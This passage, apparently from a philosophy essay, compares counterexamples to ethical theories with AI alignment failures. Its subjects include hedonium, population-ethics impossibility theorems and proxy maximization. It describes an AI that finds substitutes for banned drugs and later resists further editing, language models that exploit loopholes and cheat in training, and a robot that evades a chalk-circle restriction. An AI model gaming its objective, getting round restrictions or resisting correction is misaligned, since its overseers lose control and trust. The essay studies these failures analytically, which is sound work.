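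*Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2014) explains how an AI might build that universe. It would turn matter into "hedonium", the arrangement that produces pleasure most efficiently. To save resources, it might leave out memory, perception and language, simulate the remaining circuits coarsely, replace repeated calculations with stored answers, and let many minds share most of their machinery. Bostrom specifies that the AI takes only shortcuts that preserve pleasure as the AI defines it. Hedonists get what they asked for if that definition is right, but they have the same complaint as Hibbard if it is wrong and a mind made of stored answers feels nothing.

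According to LessWrong's definition of hedonium, some people would welcome such a universe, while others take its undesirability as evidence that people value more than happiness. In *Utilitronium Shockwaves vs. Gradients of Bliss*, Pearce (2019) argues that classical utilitarians seem committed to converting all accessible matter, including human beings, and to sending self-replicating probes at close to the speed of light to convert other galaxies. He has some sympathy with them, since people rarely complain that ecstasy lasts too long, and presumably no one who felt a far greater ecstasy would want it to stop. But this is weak evidence that the outcome would be good, because the contented people lying on the ground in Muehlhauser and Helm's example wouldn't want to get up either.

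Pearce suggests that the prospect does not appeal to people partly because they expect to lose their identities. He describes a compromise in which the conversion spares a small region where people live enjoyable lives, since hardly anyone would mind if a rock on the far side of the Moon became hedonium. His account of how people would react seems right. Sparing the region would still reduce total pleasure, so a hedonist can recommend it as a concession to what people will tolerate, but not as the best outcome.

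The philosopher Neil Sinhababu, in *Naturalistic Arguments for Ethical Hedonism*, gives a defender's reason for distrusting the contrary judgement. In slightly simplified form, his argument runs:

- (1) The reliability of a process that produces beliefs is the probability that those beliefs are true.
- (2) Looking inward at what an experience is like is a reliable process, and it produces the belief that pleasure is good.
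- (3) No other process that produces moral beliefs is independently reliable.
- (4) So pleasure is probably the only good thing.

Premise (2) responds to Cummins's complaint that nobody can calibrate intuition. Sinhababu thinks we can test introspection on non-moral matters, such as whether sounds have volume, and then trust it about pleasure, just as Galileo tested his telescope before trusting it. To support premise (3), he points out that human societies have disagreed even about whether genocide is permissible, so the processes that produced those opinions must often go wrong. He adds that evolution shaped our moral beliefs to help our ancestors survive and reproduce, so it would be a coincidence if they were also true.

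Sinhababu doesn't discuss hedonium, but his argument applies to it. The judgement that a universe of tiny blissful minds would be bad comes from one of the processes he distrusts, because it isn't an introspective report of anyone's experience. He also holds that pleasure is good whenever it occurs and whoever has it, so a mind's lack of memory or language doesn't make its pleasure less valuable.

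The argument depends heavily on premise (3), because we might learn from introspection that pleasure is good, but we can't learn from it that nothing else is. Also, everyone who has ever examined a pleasure had a memory and a point of view at the time, so the belief that bliss is just as good without them is an extrapolation from ordinary minds to extreme ones. Sinhababu could reply that we readily extend what we know about the volume of sounds to other creatures that hear.

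Sinhababu's main example of moral error is genocide, which raises a more awkward problem. On his view, the belief that genocide is wrong has no independent support and has to follow from facts about pleasure and pain. In ordinary circumstances it does. But a machine that could build the universe of blissful minds would first have to use up the matter in everyone now alive, and doing so would increase total pleasure. A hedonist who thinks this would be wrong can't explain why from the resulting balance of pleasure and pain alone. One reader of a short story, *what i did in the hedonium shockwave*, considers a universe of optimized experience clearly better, but thinks that converting people by force would violate their property rights.

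Like a Goodhart effect, edge instantiation can't settle this dispute, because Yudkowsky assumes that human values are complex, which a hedonist denies. Critics of hedonism still have to defend their judgement that the blissful universe is bad.

### Sorting the examples

Most of the alarming examples in the alignment literature involve misstated aims. Yudkowsky imagines a machine that is told to fill a cauldron and floods the workplace, because its score keeps rising with the amount of water. No moral theory recommends the flood, a universe of paperclips, or a population with paralysed grins. Nor does any recommend creating Muehlhauser and Helm's minds with enormous reward signals, if those minds feel nothing. These stories give us good reason to be careful when programming a machine, but they don't count against any theory in ethics.

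The blissful universe and the painless extinction that Smart described are objections to a theory's aim. In both, the agent achieves exactly what the theory values, and the only question is whether the theory values the right thing.

Whether other examples show an error in stating an aim or a potential counterexample to a theory depends on whose aim it is. Hibbard treated the AI that modifies people to make them easier to satisfy as an error in his proposal, presumably because he wanted people to be satisfied with lives something like the ones they have. For a philosopher who thinks that well-being is life satisfaction, the same AI is a potential counterexample. A minister who asks for maximum safety and gets universal house arrest has probably forgotten to mention freedom. If he believed that only safety mattered, he would have no complaint, and we would have to argue with him about the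 value of freedom.

### Where to look for a counterexample

Edge instantiation helps a critic who objects to an aim find a bad case, which the method of counterexamples explains how to use but not how to find. Russell's observation suggests looking at what a theory leaves out. The critic identifies the quantity to be increased under the theory, lists the things that compete with it for resources but have no weight in the theory, and imagines a case where the quantity is at its maximum and those things are at their minimum.

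The average view in population ethics gives no weight to the number of people, so a critic can reduce the number to one. The view then implies that one person with a welfare of 101 is better than ten billion people with a welfare of 100 each. Someone who valued only equality would have to be indifferent between a world where everyone flourishes equally and one where everyone is equally miserable. Philosophers knew about cases like these long before anyone wrote about edge instantiation, but the method is a quick way to find them.

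*The Saturation View*, from the research organization Forethought, describes a much more general case, which it calls the "Monoculture Recommendation". This is the claim that, for a fixed stock of resources, no population is better than one made up entirely of identical copies of a few beings. Many theories of population ethics, not only hedonistic ones, probably recommend something close to this in practice. If a theory simply adds up the value of separate lives, and each additional life of a given kind takes the same amount of resources, the best population is uniform for the same reason that the Golem Genie's universe of tiny minds is.

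Identifying the case that scores highest is harder. Jacob Nebel observes in *Totalism without Repugnance* that the total view seems to favor a vast number of simple creatures, such as oysters, that feel mild pleasures over ten billion flourishing people. Bostrom's AI creates euphoria instead. Trammell (2019) argues in *The potatium shockwave* that if the resources an experience requires increase faster than its quality, robots spreading through space would maximize welfare by creating mediocre experiences, though they would generally create better ones if their time were limited.

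As with Parfit's populations, the answer depends on how many resources each kind of life requires. Suppose that keeping a mind running takes f units of resources and giving it w units of pleasure takes another w². Pleasure per unit of resources is then w/(f + w²), which is highest when w = √f. If f is 100, the best minds have 10 units of pleasure each. If engineers reduce f to 1, the best minds have only 1 unit each, but the same resources support a hundred times as many of them. The optimum is then extreme in the number of minds, as it was in the number of smiles, rather than in the intensity of pleasure.

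Many good counterexamples come from ordinary situations rather than extreme ones. The sheriff case against utilitarianism is set in an ordinary town, and the theory that promises bind absolutely fails when someone who has promised to meet a friend for lunch comes across an emergency on the way. A rule that only forbids certain acts has no quantity to maximize, so the method gives no guidance on where to look. Even when there is a maximum, Yudkowsky warns that a very capable agent would search far more options than people can imagine, so a critic who looks in the right direction may still miss the outcome the agent would choose.

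## Repairing a theory and blocking a strategy

When someone finds a bad outcome, the obvious response is to rule it out. Programmers can do this by adding a penalty to an objective, and philosophers by adding a clause to a theory. In both fields, such patches have often worked for a while and then needed further patches.

### Yudkowsky's happiness machine

Yudkowsky describes the programmers' version in *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry on the AI alignment website Arbital. An AI has an objective U, and its highest-scoring option X turns out to be bad. The programmers subtract a penalty P that covers X and whatever else they recognize as the same mistake, so the objective becomes U − P. The AI then picks the option that scores highest on the new objective. This is often a close substitute for X that P doesn't cover, because options that resemble X tend to have the same results, which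 score highly on U.

Suppose that giving people heroin scores 90, giving them cocaine scores 88, and taking out their garbage scores 5. A penalty of 100 for giving heroin reduces its score to −10, so the AI switches to cocaine. A penalty of a million would have the same effect, since the AI never incurs it.

In Yudkowsky's story, an AI has the goal of making people happy, where happiness is a state of human brains. He stipulates that it won't create tiny minds. At first it organizes files, tells jokes and helps landladies with the garbage. When the programmers give it more computing power, it starts planning to administer heroin. They notice in time and add a penalty, so it plans to use cocaine instead. When they have penalized every prohibited drug, it plans to invent a new one. They manage to define and penalize "forcibly administering any psychoactive drug", so it plans to build a separate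 machine to do it, and later to pay humans. They extend the penalty to anyone who drugs people involuntarily, taking care that the AI won't try to shut down the nicer parts of psychiatric hospitals. It then plans an advertising campaign for heroin. They penalize persuasion as well, and it goes back to helping landladies with the garbage.

The AI seems to behave well until it becomes able to resist further editing. It then notices that it could make human brains produce extreme amounts of their own opiates and look after the twitching bodies. Each patch addressed the options the AI had at the time, and failed when the AI gained new ones. The lack of visible problems after the last patch was therefore poor evidence that the objective had been repaired.

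Yudkowsky expects the problem to recur when three conditions hold. The first is that the AI chooses actions for their consequences, or searches in some other way that favours options similar to X for the same reason it favoured X. The second is that the domain is rich, meaning the options near X are too varied for anyone to be sure of having described them all. The third is that the AI has no exact specification of what is valuable in that domain.

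Tic-tac-toe isn't a rich domain, so if a player's objective penalizes the centre square, we can check the other eight and see that none is an equal substitute. The centre lies on four winning lines, a corner on three and a side square on two. Nobody can check every molecule that causes euphoria. Chess is much richer than tic-tac-toe, but a chess program can have an exact definition of checkmate, so its programmers don't need endless patches to specify which positions are good. Yudkowsky imagines an early, incompetent program that keeps moving its queen to the right edge of the board. Forbidding that might well lead it to move the queen to the left edge instead.

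The patch "do X, but not in any way that has low value" is more complicated than it sounds, because a short phrase like "low value" can describe a complicated category. "Poisonous" is a short word too, but the boundary between poisonous and harmless molecules is extremely complicated.

People exploit laws in a similar way, and so did an early AI program. In the early 1980s, Douglas Lenat's Eurisko designed fleets for a naval wargame. It used warships as fuel tenders so that the tenders could trade places with damaged ships at the front. The organizers changed the rules to stop this, but Lenat reported that the changes created more loopholes than they removed, including one that let a fleet sink its own damaged ships to stay agile.

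Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, tested patching more systematically. They built 72 simulated systems of rules, some of them based on real regulations, and trained a language model to score well in each. After each round, they added a new rule against each loophole the model had exploited. They continued this for 100 rounds in five of the systems. Scores levelled off early, but the model kept finding loopholes, and the later ones often used the old mechanism while complying with the wording of the patches. Increasing the penalties up to twentyfold delayed the first loophole but had little effect on how many known loopholes the model eventually found. Many of the patches addressed visible behaviour rather than its cause, so more careful rules might work better.

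### Learning from the patches

The AI researcher Stuart Armstrong suggests that an AI could treat patches as examples of what to avoid. Suppose a cleaning robot rushes through its work and knocks over a white vase, so its owner tells it not to break white vases. It then breaks a blue one and a red one, and the owner adds a patch each time. A better robot would infer what the patches were meant to prevent and stop breaking vases. Even the first patch requires some learning, because the robot has to recognize white vases in any room and any light.

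A rule about all vases is also simpler than a list of colours, which gives a learner some reason to prefer it. Armstrong hopes that an AI could go much further and infer a rule against imprisoning small children from patches about quite different things. He worries that it might instead learn to manipulate the human. The patches all followed a human's complaint, and preventing complaints is a simple rule too.

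*Countdown-Code* (2026) supports the modest part of this hope. The researchers penalized a language model whenever they detected it cheating on its training tasks. As they increased the penalty, its rate of cheating also fell on two other sets of programming problems, from 38 to 15 percent and from 14 to 3 percent. The effect extended only to other programming tasks, and some cheating remained.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes a method that detects new kinds of cheating during training and updates the penalties to match. The method improved a model's answers in clinical counselling and creative writing, but it can penalize a pattern only after the model has started to produce it. That delay is acceptable while programmers can still edit the model, but in Yudkowsky's story the worst plan appears when they no longer can.

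Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, commented on the Arbital entry that maximizing something minus ad hoc penalties looks "totally doomed", so he doubted that reasonable people would build such a system. He took the problem as a reason to avoid explicit objectives. Yudkowsky answered that he expected advanced agents to end up maximizing something over a rich domain anyway. He proposes giving an AI a list of approved strategies instead of forbidden ones.

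### Zagzebski's recipe

After Gettier, philosophers tried to repair the definition of knowledge as justified true belief by strengthening "justified" or adding a fourth condition. Zagzebski (1994), in *The Inescapability of Gettier Problems*, argues that nearly all such repairs must fail, and she gives a procedure for constructing the counterexample:

- (1) Start with a belief that meets every condition in the definition except truth, and is false through bad luck.
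- (2) Add some good luck, unconnected with the person's reasons for the belief, that makes it true after all.

The belief now satisfies the whole definition, but the person is right only by accident.

Alvin Plantinga proposed, roughly, that a true belief is knowledge if the believer's faculties produced it while working properly in a suitable environment. Zagzebski imagines Mary, whose eyesight is good but not perfect. In dim light she sees a man in her husband's usual chair and believes her husband is in the living room. The man is his brother, whom she has strong reason to think is in Australia. Her faculties are working as well as they do on other evenings, when she is right, so her belief meets Plantinga's condition even though it is false. Now suppose her husband is sitting on the other side of the room, where she can't see him. Her belief is then true, but it isn't knowledge.

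The first step is possible whenever the other conditions leave a gap between justification and truth. Some philosophers tried to close it by requiring that no further evidence would undermine the belief. But there is always further evidence against a false belief, so a strict version of this requirement excludes every false belief and makes the word "true" redundant in the definition. Zagzebski finds this version unreasonably strong.

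A weaker version, which counts only evidence the person might easily come across, faces a new counterexample. Dr Jones believes that her patient has virus X because he has all the symptoms and a high level of antibodies. But an unknown virus is causing the symptoms, and the antibodies remain from an old infection. He has also just caught virus X, too recently for it to have affected his symptoms or antibody level. Dr Jones's belief is true and her evidence is excellent, but the evidence has nothing to do with the infection that makes her belief true.

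A repair can also be too broad. If knowledge required perfect eyesight and attention, Mary wouldn't know her husband was in the room even when she was looking straight at him. The programmers face the same difficulty when they try to forbid involuntary drugging without closing good psychiatric wards.

The recipe relies on the gap, so even before studying a particular repair, a critic can be confident that a counterexample exists. But the recipe produces counterexamples only in Weatherson's sense, so someone with strong enough reasons for the definition could insist that Mary does know.

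### Average welfare and critical levels

Population ethics has a similar series of repairs, most of them meant to avoid the repugnant conclusion. The average view avoids it but has implausible implications when lives are bad. If ten people each have a welfare of −50, adding ten more at −40 raises the average to −45, so the addition is an improvement on this view. Parfit imagined tyrants who torture nearly everyone and truthfully promise to make any new children suffer slightly less than their parents. On the average view, people in this world ought to have children, which Parfit thought absurd.

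Arrhenius (2000), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies*, examines three more recent repairs. Charles Blackorby, Walter Bossert and David Donaldson proposed subtracting a positive "critical level" k from each person's welfare u before adding up the results:

value = (u₁ − k) + (u₂ − k) + … + (uₙ − k).

If k is 5, a life at 0.2 counts as −4.8, so a larger population of such lives is worse instead of better. But adding one person at −10 counts as −15, while adding ten people at +3 counts as 10 × (3 − 5), or −20. The theory therefore ranks adding one person who suffers above adding ten whose lives are worth living, which Arrhenius calls the Sadistic Conclusion. In a more extreme case, the theory ranks adding a million people at −100, which counts as −105 million, above adding 53 million people at +3, which counts as −106 million.

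Yew-Kwang Ng's compromise multiplies average welfare by 1 + k + k² + …, with one term per person and k between 0 and 1 (here k is a weight, not a critical level). If k is 0.9, the multiplier never reaches 10, so a population at welfare 0.2 is worth less than 2 however large it is. If we start with one person at 100, adding two people at +1 gives an average of 34 and a multiplier of 2.71, for a value of about 92. Adding one person at −1 instead gives an average of 49.5 and a multiplier of 1.9, for a value of about 94, so the theory again ranks adding the sufferer higher. *Revisiting variable value population principles* proves that, given a fairly mild technical condition, a large class of similar principles can avoid the repugnant conclusion only by implying the sadistic one.

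Theodore Sider's principle counts the best-off person in full and gives each successively worse-off person a smaller weight. Adding good lives then never makes a population worse, but the weights favour inequality. If each weight is 0.9 times the one before, two people at 50 have a value of 50 + 45 = 95. One person at 60 and another at 39 have a value of 60 + 35.1 = 95.1, so the principle ranks them higher, although they are unequal and have less welfare in total. Sider rejected the principle for this reason.

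### What Arrhenius proved

Arrhenius shows that these failures aren't due to a lack of ingenuity. He considers rankings that depend only on people's welfare and compare every possible population with every other. No such ranking satisfies all of these conditions:

- (1) If two populations are the same size and everyone in the first is better off than everyone in the second, the first is better.
- (2) If it is bad to add some people who are worse off than the existing population, it is at least as bad to add a larger number who are even worse off.
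- (3) For some number q, adding q excellent lives and one slightly bad life is at least as good as adding q + 1 lives barely worth living.
- (4) Some population of excellent lives is at least as good as any population of lives barely worth living.
- (5) Adding people with bad lives is never better than adding people with good ones.
- (6) A population with perfect equality is never worse than an unequal one of the same size with a lower average.

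To see why, let 100 be an excellent life, −1 a slightly bad one, and 1 to 4 lives barely worth living. Condition (4) gives us a group of p people at 100, the core, that is at least as good as any population at levels 1 to 4. Take q from condition (3), let m be a very large number, and compare five populations:

- V: p + q + m people, all at 2.
- W: the core, q more people at 100, and m people at 1.
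- X: the core, q more people at 100, and one person at −1.
- Y: the core and q + 1 people at 4.
- Z: the core and q + m people at 3.

V is at least as good as W by (6), because m is large enough to bring W's average below 2. W is at least as good as X by (5), and X is at least as good as Y by (3).

Y is also at least as good as Z. By (4), the core alone is at least as good as a population of p + q + m people at 4, and by (6) that population is at least as good as Z. If Z were better than Y, the core alone would be better than Y, so adding the people at 4 would be bad. By (2), adding the larger number at 3 would then be at least as bad, which contradicts the assumption that Z is better than Y.

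So V is at least as good as Z. But V and Z are the same size and everyone in Z is better off than everyone in V, so (1) implies that Z is better than V. The six conditions therefore contradict each other.

Someone who accepts the repugnant conclusion can simply reject (4). Arrhenius (2011), in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, closes off this reply with a theorem that doesn't rule out the repugnant conclusion. Its five conditions, stated roughly, are condition (1) and the following:

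- A slight loss to one person is worth accepting if it raises enough other people from barely good lives to excellent ones.
- A slight loss to one better-off person is worth accepting if it brings enough worse-off people up to the same level.
- Some amount of suffering is so bad that adding any number of people with good lives is at least as good as adding it.
- Some number of excellent lives is at least as good an addition as some number of terrible lives together with any number of lives barely worth living.

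The total view violates the last of these. For example, it ranks a population with ten billion people at −100 and 11 trillion at 0.2 above one with ten billion people at 100. Many people who can accept the repugnant conclusion would find this much harder to accept.

Neither theorem shows which condition is false. One reply to the first is that some populations are neither better nor worse than others, nor equally good. Arrhenius doubts that someone who cares only about welfare could explain why. The second theorem's conditions require the comparisons, so giving this reply there means rejecting one of the conditions. The second theorem also assumes that a finite number of slight steps connects any two levels of welfare, and a theory on which this is false can satisfy all five conditions.

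### A curve through every point

Williamson regards the long series of definitions of knowledge as a case of overfitting. Philosophers added a condition with "and" when a definition let in too much, or an alternative with "or" when it let in too little, much as Ptolemy's followers added epicycles. He illustrates the danger with curve fitting, where a scientist can find a polynomial that passes exactly through any finite set of measurements, including the mistaken ones. Each new measurement then usually requires a new polynomial, and the old and new curves can differ enormously at extreme values, where the term with the highest power dominates.

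Suppose that y really equals x, and that someone measures it correctly at 0, 1, 3 and 4 but records 3 instead of 2 at x = 2. The polynomial through all five points is

y = x + x(x − 1)(x − 3)(x − 4)/4.

At x = 5 it gives 15 instead of 5, and at x = 10 it gives 955 instead of 10. The best-fitting straight line misses all five points slightly and gives 10.2 at x = 10.

Powers, in *Moral Overfitting*, applies the idea to ethics. Kant's principle that we should treat humanity always as an end makes no distinction between men and women, but Kant also claimed that husbands are superior to wives. Powers suggests that we can see the second claim as an extra clause that fits the principle to what people around Kant thought about marriage. Under the resulting theory, inequality in income and public life is also acceptable, so fitting the principle to one false judgement produces many more. Powers worries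 that philosophers run a similar risk when they revise their principles to fit each new variation on the trolley problem.

Some moral judgements are probably mistaken too, just as some measurements are. As evidence, Beckstead, in *On the overwhelming importance of shaping the far future*, cites absurd practices that people have accepted, research on biases, and deep inconsistencies in common moral convictions. Arrhenius's theorems give an exact example of such an inconsistency, if most of us accept their conditions. Hanson, in *Why health is not special*, concludes that the more error we expect in our intuitions, the simpler our principles should be. Powers would use simplicity only to break ties, because a more complex principle may explain more or cover a wider range of cases.

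Whether a much-patched moral theory behaves like the polynomial at the extremes depends on the kind of patch. The polynomial goes wrong far from the corrected points because correcting it at one point changes it nearly everywhere. A critical level of 5 has a similarly wide effect, since it subtracts 5 from the value of every life. This makes little difference to the total for ten excellent lives, but it lowers the total for a trillion lives by 5 trillion.

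By contrast, an exception for a particular case leaves the rest of the theory unchanged. Suppose a hedonist adds "but never hang an innocent person". The new theory still agrees with hedonism wherever no hanging is involved, including about the universe of tiny blissful minds. We should expect such a theory to behave at the extremes as it did before the patch, and that behavior may already be bad. A theory without patches isn't necessarily reliable at the extremes either, since the straight line did well at x = 10 because the true relationship in that example was linear.

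Additions can also be progress. Williamson's example is Saul Kripke's work on the logic of possibility and necessity, which added a parameter for possible worlds and was very fruitful. Williamson also acknowledges that AI systems for recognizing faces and predicting text succeed with almost unlimited numbers of parameters. He replies that they learn from vast amounts of mostly accurate data, and that we judge them by their predictions, not by whether they explain anything. This is more encouraging for Armstrong than for moral philosophers, because a cleaning robot only has to predict what its owner would object to. Its predictions are least reliable in extreme situations, where it has few or no examples.

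### Why the repairs continue

Each of these repairs removes the case that prompted it but leaves the cause in place. The happiness machine still has the goal of producing a certain brain state, however many drugs its programmers ban. Mary's belief can still be false when her faculties are working properly. And no new formula for the value of a population makes Arrhenius's conditions consistent.

The causes differ, however, and so do the ways to end the series. A philosopher who understands Zagzebski's recipe can close the gap between justification and truth, or stop trying to define knowledge this way. A population ethicist who understands the theorems can stop looking for a complete ranking that satisfies every condition and decide which condition to give up. Nobody has proved anything comparable about penalties. Yudkowsky's claim is a prediction based on his three conditions, and it would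 be wrong if an AI learned what its patches had in common.

An optimizer also tends to stay close to the boundary of a patch, for a reason with no counterpart in philosophy. If happiness rises with the dose of a drug and the penalty starts at 50 milligrams, the AI will give 49.9. In population ethics, a repair may fail far from the case it was meant to fix. The critical level was meant for enormous populations of barely good lives, but it causes trouble in a choice between creating one sufferer and creating ten mildly happy people. Philosophers can examine that choice as soon as someone proposes the theory, whereas programmers who wait to see what their AI plans will discover only the failures it can already cause.

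*Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (Eckersley 2019) applies Arrhenius's theorems to AIs whose objectives rank all populations. Learning the objective from people doesn't help, because people's choices between pairs of populations can form a circle like the one from V to Z. Eckersley proposes that the objective should leave some comparisons undecided. It must leave at least two undecided in each circle, because if only one were open, the others would settle it. The AI then needs a policy for undecided cases, such as asking a person or doing nothing, and Eckersley thinks none of the available policies is ideal.

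Still, an AI that violates one of Arrhenius's conditions may be like the promise-keeping machine, which has no reason to cause car crashes. Suppose an AI ranks populations with a critical level of 5. If it has to add either one person at −10 or ten people at +3, it will add the person at −10. But if it can add nobody, it will, because that scores 0 and both other options score less. If it can add someone at 100, it will do that instead. The happiness machine, by contrast, does have a reason to look for substitutes for heroin, because they are the highest-scoring options left.

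## Having no counterexamples compared with being safe to maximize

An agent that can simply add nobody never faces the choice that embarrasses the critical-level theory, so a theory can have a counterexample that does no harm when somebody maximizes it. Could a theory also be dangerous to maximize without having a counterexample? A sceptic who thinks that extreme optimization demands nothing new of ethics can argue that it couldn't:

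- (1) Any bad outcome that an optimizer would bring about by following a theory is a possible case.
- (2) The theory ranks that outcome above every other feasible one, and considered judgement condemns it.
- (3) So the outcome is a counterexample to the theory.
- (4) So a theory with no counterexamples is safe to maximize, and the old standard already contains the new one.

Most of this argument is right. Premise (1) is hard to dispute, since philosophers already use cases far stranger than anything a machine could cause, including populations of any size. Premise (2) needs a small correction because a bad outcome can be the best one available. If a doctor has one dose of a drug and two dying patients, somebody will die, and it is not a mistake for a theory to rank saving one of them highest. So the premise should require a considered judgement that the outcome is worse than another the agent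 could have brought about. People also need to judge the outcome correctly, which they may be unable to do if it is full of alien minds.

The step to (4) also assumes that the agent knows what its actions will do. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls an agent's world model exploitable if it reverses the true order of at least one pair of ways of behaving, and proves that such reversals are essentially unavoidable when the agent has a rich enough range of behaviour. An agent with a correct ethical theory can therefore still cause a disaster if its beliefs about the world are false.

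With these qualifications the argument is sound. A theory that ranks every pair of possible outcomes correctly can't rank a bad outcome highest when a better one was available. But nobody has such a theory, and Arrhenius's theorems make one unlikely in population ethics. In practice we have to choose between imperfect theories, and the theory that does better on one test can do worse on the other.

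### Five outcomes and two theories

Suppose there are five possible outcomes, a, b, c, d and e, with values of 10, 8, 6, 4 and 0 according to considered judgement. Theory A ranks them, from best to worst, a, e, d, c, b, and theory B ranks them e, a, b, c, d.

Five outcomes make ten pairs. Theory A gets six of them wrong because it reverses the order of everything except a. Theory B gets four wrong, all because it ranks e too high. Moving e to the bottom would correct B, while correcting A requires moving three outcomes. A philosopher who counts errors will prefer B, but maximizing B brings about e, the worst outcome, while maximizing A brings about a, the best.

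The philosopher might answer that big errors should count for more than small ones. If we add up the differences in value across the misranked pairs, B's errors come to 28 and A's to 26, so A is slightly ahead. But if e were worth 3 instead of 0, the totals would be 16 for B and 17 for A. Theory A would then do worse on both the number of errors and their total size, yet it would still be much better to maximize, because maximizing it leads to an outcome worth 10 instead of one worth 3.

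The tests come apart because a counterexample often compares two options, while an optimizer chooses from a long list. We can check how often each theory picks the best option from every list that the five outcomes allow:

| Options on the list | Possible lists | A picks the best | B picks the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Theory A is right whenever option a is on the list, and theory B is right whenever option e isn't. Longer lists are more likely to include both a and e, so B's advantage disappears once the list has three options.

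The contrast grows with the number of outcomes. Suppose a theory puts the worst of 1,000 outcomes first and ranks the rest perfectly. It gets only 999 of 499,500 pairs wrong, or 0.2 percent, yet maximizing it produces the worst outcome. Maximizing a theory that puts the best outcome first and reverses all the others produces the best outcome, even though the theory gets 99.8 percent of pairs wrong. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) proves a general result of this kind about choosing the highest-scoring of many answers from a language model. It shows that the share of misranked pairs is not enough, by itself, to set a limit on the resulting loss that holds for all problems.

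Neth defines two measures of the damage done by maximizing a proxy, which also apply to theories. Ideal proxy loss is the value of the best feasible outcome minus the value of the outcome that maximizing the proxy produces. This loss is 0 for A and 10 for B. Actual proxy loss replaces the best feasible outcome with the status quo. If the world is now at c, worth 6, maximizing B loses 6 and maximizing A gains 4. Neither measure depends on how the theory ranks the outcomes that the agent doesn't choose.

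Both measures depend on what is feasible. If e is out of reach, B makes no mistakes, so programmers who tested it on a weak machine would find nothing wrong, as happened with the happiness machine while it helped landladies. If a is out of reach, A produces e too. An agent following A would then become safer by becoming more powerful, provided its new powers let it achieve a. Until then, or if it searched carelessly and settled for its second choice, it would be as dangerous as an agent following B.

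Critics of hedonism think it is like B because it is reliable about ordinary pleasures and pains but disastrously wrong about the universe of tiny blissful minds. The theory that promises bind absolutely is a little more like A, since it can go wrong in a case as ordinary as a promise to meet for lunch.

### Proxies that never reverse a ranking

AI researchers have also studied the stricter standard, which a theory fails if it ranks even one pair of options the wrong way round. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy and the true reward "hackable" if they rank at least one pair of policies, or ways of behaving, in opposite orders. Ties don't count as reversals. If we treat an ethical theory as the proxy and considered judgement as the true reward, an unhackable theory is roughly one without counterexamples.

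Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the robot earns a point each for the attic and the bedroom but nothing for the kitchen, it never prefers a worse result to a better one. If it earns a point only for the attic, it prefers cleaning just the attic to cleaning the other two rooms, so this reward is a hackable proxy. Roughly, a proxy can safely omit details if together they matter no more than any single thing it includes.

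This standard becomes much harder to meet once the options include gambles. Suppose the true values of a, c and e are 10, 6 and 0, and a proxy scores them 10, 2 and 0. The proxy ranks them correctly, but an even gamble between a and e has an expected value of 5 on both scales, which is below c's true value of 6 and above its proxy score of 2. Skalse and colleagues prove that if an agent can freely vary the probabilities of its actions, a proxy avoids every such reversal only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if either the proxy or the true reward is indifferent between all policies. This holds even among policies that score close to the maximum.

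This should worry a philosopher who compares gambles by expected value, because a theory without counterexamples has to rank gambles exactly as the truth about value does, not just approximately. The theorem is less worrying for someone who only wants a theory that is safe to maximize. A theory that ranks an outcome worth 9.9 above one worth 10 has a counterexample, but maximizing it does almost no harm. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the no-counterexamples standard "clearly too restrictive" and argues that a good definition of reward hacking should set a threshold of true reward below which hacking has occurred.

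Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition may be too strict. Their example is a proxy for washing dishes that gives no credit for solving climate change. This is an enormous misranking, but a robot is unlikely to solve climate change while learning to wash dishes. They suggest that future work should weight each misranking by the probability that an agent will encounter it. Such a measure would rank A above B for an agent that can reach all five outcomes.

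Developers of language models face a practical version of this problem. They mostly judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of answer pairs it ranks correctly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) warns that accuracy may be misleading if the model in training produces answers very different from those in the test. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) adds that comparing average scores misses disagreements about the highest-scoring answers, which have a larger effect on training.

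Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, show that some errors even help. A language model that is much more likely to give mediocre answers than excellent ones can get stuck on the mediocre ones for a very long time, so a proxy that wrongly scores them as bad can speed up training. Errors about answers that the model hardly ever gives have a negligible effect. The accuracy measure usually predicted the results of training better when Shang and colleagues adjusted it for how harmful each error was, although the correlation was sometimes still weak. So an error's harm depends on the starting point and the search method as well as the feasible set, none of which is part of the ranking itself.

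### Two claims about dangerous amounts of optimization

The five outcomes show that a flawed theory can be safe to maximize, but many writers on AI risk expect this to be very rare. Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson, in *Extinction Risks from AI*, formulate the "weak version of Extinction-level Goodhart's Law", the hypothesis that pursuing virtually any goal specification to the extreme would cause human extinction. They take no position on whether it is true. The argument they set out for it runs roughly as follows:

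- (1) Any realistic attempt to specify human values in full will be imperfect, because concepts such as happiness and being alive are hard to define in terms of physics.
- (2) Unless something constrains it, an agent with a misspecified goal has a reason to disrupt its environment, because it can use almost anything as a resource.
- (3) In the extreme, this disruption would kill everyone, since people need their bodies and their environment to survive.
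- (4) Restrictions won't stop a sufficiently powerful agent, because the world offers too many ways around them.

To illustrate (4), they imagine a robot ordered to stay inside a chalk circle. It could persuade someone outside to act for it, build a second robot, or rub out the chalk.

The argument needs (2) to show that a mistaken goal leads to catastrophe. Theory A is misspecified too, yet an agent that pursues it to the extreme produces the best outcome, so misspecification alone doesn't make a goal dangerous. (2) gives a reason to think that maximizing a typical misspecified goal would produce something more like e. That reason is strong for goals that more matter and energy would always further, such as making smiles or pleasure, but weaker for a goal like "shut down now". Kovarik and colleagues intend the hypothesis to cover deontological goals, provided those goals pick out some actions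 as best. But an agent that only had to avoid breaking promises could succeed by making none, and would have no obvious use for the Earth's resources.

On the weak version, almost every misspecified goal has some level of optimization at which pursuing it is fatal. This is also easy to confuse with the much stronger claim that a single level is fatal for all of those goals. Suppose the nth goal in an endless list became fatal once optimization reached level n. Every goal would then be fatal at some level, but at any given level, the goals later in the list would not yet be fatal.

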